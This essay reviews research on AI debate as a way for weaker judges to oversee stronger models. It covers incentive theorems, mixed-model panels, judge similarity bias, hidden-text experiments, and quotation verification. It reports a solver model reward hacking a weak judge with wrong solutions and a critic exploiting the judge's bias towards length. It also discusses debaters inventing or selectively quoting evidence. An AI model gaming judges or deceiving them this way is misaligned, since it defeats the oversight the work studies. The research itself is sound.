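Two debaters may have an incentive to push their own positions even if they could produce a better answer together. Young shows this with a game in which each debater either contributes its private knowledge or pushes its own position. The joint answer scores $R$ if both contribute, $P$ if both push, and $S$ if only one contributes, with $R > P > S$. Each debater receives that score, plus a bonus $\lambda$ if it pushes.

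With invented values of $R = 1$, $P = 0.8$ and $S = 0.5$ and a bonus of 0.1, the debater that moves first gets 1 by contributing and 0.9 by pushing, so it contributes and the other does the same. If the bonus is 0.3, pushing gives the first debater 1.1. It pushes, the other follows, and the joint score drops to 0.8, even though the second debater would have contributed if the first had. In general, cooperation fails once the bonus exceeds $R - P$, the amount the debaters stood to gain by combining what they know.

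Young's debaters at least both want a good joint answer. In the original proposal, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they don't share that goal, and cooperation might fail more easily. A judge could restore some of the incentive to cooperate by rewarding whichever debater reveals the most useful information. In Wexley, though, a debater arguing that the school must close has no reason to mention a grant that could save it.

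### Testing the theorem's assumptions

Young concludes that models trained on the same data gain nothing from debating each other, but the theorem requires identical subspaces, which identical data need not produce. Young acknowledges that models can also diverge because of their size, their fine-tuning or chance differences in training. Different data can also leave two models with much the same useful knowledge. When Fan and colleagues removed news publishers and sites that block crawlers from a model's training text, its general test scores hardly changed. With retrieval, even two copies of one model can draw on different information if only one can search the *Courier*.

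Debate can help even when the debaters are the same model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without an opponent, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic that attacked the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

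The solver and critic knew the same things, but the critic still helped because the judge was fallible. Young's theorem assumes a perfect judge, so it leaves out a large part of what debate is for. The training was delicate, however. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length.

Linear scoring is also a strong assumption, because it gives partial credit for partial knowledge. A parent who wants to know whether the state might pay for the roof gets little from either document alone. Young drops linear scoring to construct an example of compositional knowledge, in which each model scores zero by itself. The formula may therefore understate the gain when facts are useful only in combination. Young defends the assumption by noting that any smooth curve looks straight close up, which is reasonable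 for small improvements to an answer but less so for a yes-or-no question.

The least realistic assumption is that debaters pool everything they know, which requires both to debate perfectly. Young accepts that the formula gives an upper limit, and experiments with mixed teams of models suggest that real debates fall well short of it.

### Debates between different models

In most of these experiments, several models answer a question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers, with no judge. The results therefore show whether models pool knowledge, but not whether a supervisor can catch a lie.

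*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that three small models debating for three rounds did no better than a majority vote over nine separate answers from the same models, for the same amount of computing. Accuracy depended on the strength of the team, from 93.7% for three strong models to 75.6% for three weak ones, and including more model families didn't help once strength was accounted for. Pooling votes from different models did beat the best single model by a good margin, so their differences were useful even without discussion. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) similarly found that mixed teams only occasionally beat the best team made up of a single model.

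Debate can even lead agents to abandon correct answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten agents, half running on a Llama model and half on a Ministral model, lost 14.0 percentage points of accuracy on hard general-knowledge questions when they debated, compared with 10.8 points when each agent reconsidered its answer alone. Under debate, "oracle accuracy", which normally means the share of questions that at least one agent gets right, fell from 73.5% to 65.5%, so on some questions every agent that had the correct answer gave it up. These models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights, and stronger ones may be better at keeping correct answers.

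Larger models may have the opposite problem. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models discuss 50 opinion questions. When told to test one another's positions, models from different families leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model. But whatever the team, the models ended with the option they started with in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. They weren't necessarily wrong to hold firm, since opinion questions have no right answer, but models that argue more without changing their minds are unlikely to combine what they know.

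The best result for mixed teams comes from *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), which put a malicious model on a panel with honest models from its own family. Replacing one honest model with another from a different family improved the panel's results in every setting. A model from a different family may be less likely to accept the same falsehoods, which is a good reason to want some difference between debaters.

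Models from different families are a poor stand-in for models with exclusive data, though, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. In all four accuracy studies, the models also differed in design and post-training. None gave one model documents that it withheld from another.

### What similarity does to supervision

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied similarity more directly, though not in debates. Their measure counts how often two models agree, including on the same wrong option, and then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If $c$ is the observed agreement and $e$ is the expected agreement, the score is

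$$\frac{c - e}{1 - e}.$$

A score of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

In one study, nine models judged other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). Some of the correlation arose because accurate models tend to resemble one another, but every judge still favoured similar models after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

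Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models improved more when their mistakes differed more from those of the weaker models, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they accounted for the gap in accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes. Young presents the theorem as an explanation of these findings, but it's only one possible explanation. Nobody varied the models' data, and a correlation can't show that different knowledge caused the improvement.

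Because of the bias towards similar models, a judge that resembles assistant A more than assistant B may favour A's arguments regardless of their merits. This problem doesn't arise when the debaters are two copies of one model. The evidence is mixed, since the debate experiments described next found no clear sign that judges preferred debaters built on their own model.

### Experiments with hidden texts

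The early successes of debate came from experiments in which the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, many of them from a university debating team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't see. The judges picked the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

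A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between AI models helped judges on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because it helped the honest side more. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate.

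*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. Debate helped AI judges when the debaters had an article the judges couldn't see. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

In all these experiments, both debaters had the same text and only the judge lacked information, so the results are not evidence that debate works better between assistants with different data. The experiments correspond to a debate in which assistants A and B have both read the *Courier* and the parent hasn't.

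### Weak judges and human judges

Later research found that debate sometimes helps without a hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems and another criticised the solutions for a weaker judge. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no real difference in the other two. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

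In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections against the problem. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if the result is general, debate may work poorly for licensed text, because a judge can't check an objection against an article it can't open.

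People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) draws on 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), tested debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o that cited sources.

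| Study | Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

A single adviser didn't help people in either study. Their accuracy slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% in the COVID-19 study and from 51.3% to 48.8% in the later one. The contrast between people and AI judges is less certain. The two AI judges in the table started with about 85% of answers right, so debate had much less room to help them, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also chose their questions so that about half of the human judges would start with the wrong general belief.

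### Claims the judge cannot check

When A tells the judge what the *Courier* reported, and neither the judge nor B can read the report, the judge has only A's word for it. On that point the debate becomes consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses the same term for the position of someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. People in that position are easy to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people with little confidence in their initial view were persuaded as easily by language models arguing for falsehoods as by those arguing for truths.

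The judge could ignore anything she can't read, to protect herself from invented evidence. In Wexley, that would lead her to the wrong answer, because she would ignore the *Courier*'s report of the vote, which isn't public, and rely on the district's outdated public calendar.

Verified quotation is a better solution. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, software compared each quotation with the hidden story and marked it as verified if the words matched. AI judges did worse when debaters could use only arguments, and best when debaters could use only quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A trusted service with access to the *Courier* could check quotations in the same way and show the judge only the quoted words. It couldn't check facts that a model learned in training and can't trace to a source.

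A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose the *Courier* reported that the board had voted to close the school, then added in the next sentence that the decision would lapse if the state paid for the roof. A could quote the first sentence and leave out the second. Only an opponent that had read the whole article would know to quote the rest. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, 52% of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from them.

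The *Courier* could therefore let B read the article during the debate without letting B's maker keep it or train on it. Licences already distinguish between these uses. A's maker would have to accept this exception to its exclusive rights, but would have reason to agree if judges otherwise gave A's evidence no weight.

A judge who has time to read the article does even better than one who relies on a debate about it. Khan and colleagues' best AI judge was right 92.5% of the time with the full story and 75.6% after a debate about it. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that judges did better with the article than with a debate. But nobody can read a whole newspaper archive to settle one question, so in that case the judge needs debaters to find the relevant passages.

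Where neither the judge nor the opponent can have access, an independent auditor could check a random sample of citations afterwards. If the auditor checks 5% of them, and each undetected false citation gains a debater one win, lying stops paying once the penalty for getting caught exceeds

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19$$

wins. This would discourage deliberate lies in training, but it wouldn't tell the parent whether today's claim about the school is true.

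### The experiment nobody has run

Young writes that no current research tests debate between models with truly different knowledge. To test this, researchers could make three copies of one model and continue training copy A on one publisher's archive, copy B on another's, and copy C on both, after removing articles that appear in both archives. All three would get the same post-training, as in Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese newspapers.

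The questions should include some that either archive can answer, some that only one can, and some that require a document from each. Copy C's score would show how much there was to gain from pooling the archives. If A and B scored 70% and 65% alone, C scored 82% and a judge who heard A and B debate scored 76%, then debate would have captured

$$\frac{76 - 70}{82 - 70} = 50\%$$

of the available gain. About 850 questions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that six-point improvement over A. Two copies of A should also debate each other, to show how much debate helps the judge when there is nothing to pool.

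The researchers would need to test honesty separately. In some debates, they would tell A to make a false claim about a document in its own archive and count how often the judge believed it. They would compare debates with and without verified quotations, and debates where B could and couldn't open the document. They could also vary the reward for winning to see whether the debaters stop combining their knowledge as the reward rises. Both people and AI models should act as judges, since the two have responded differently to debate so far.
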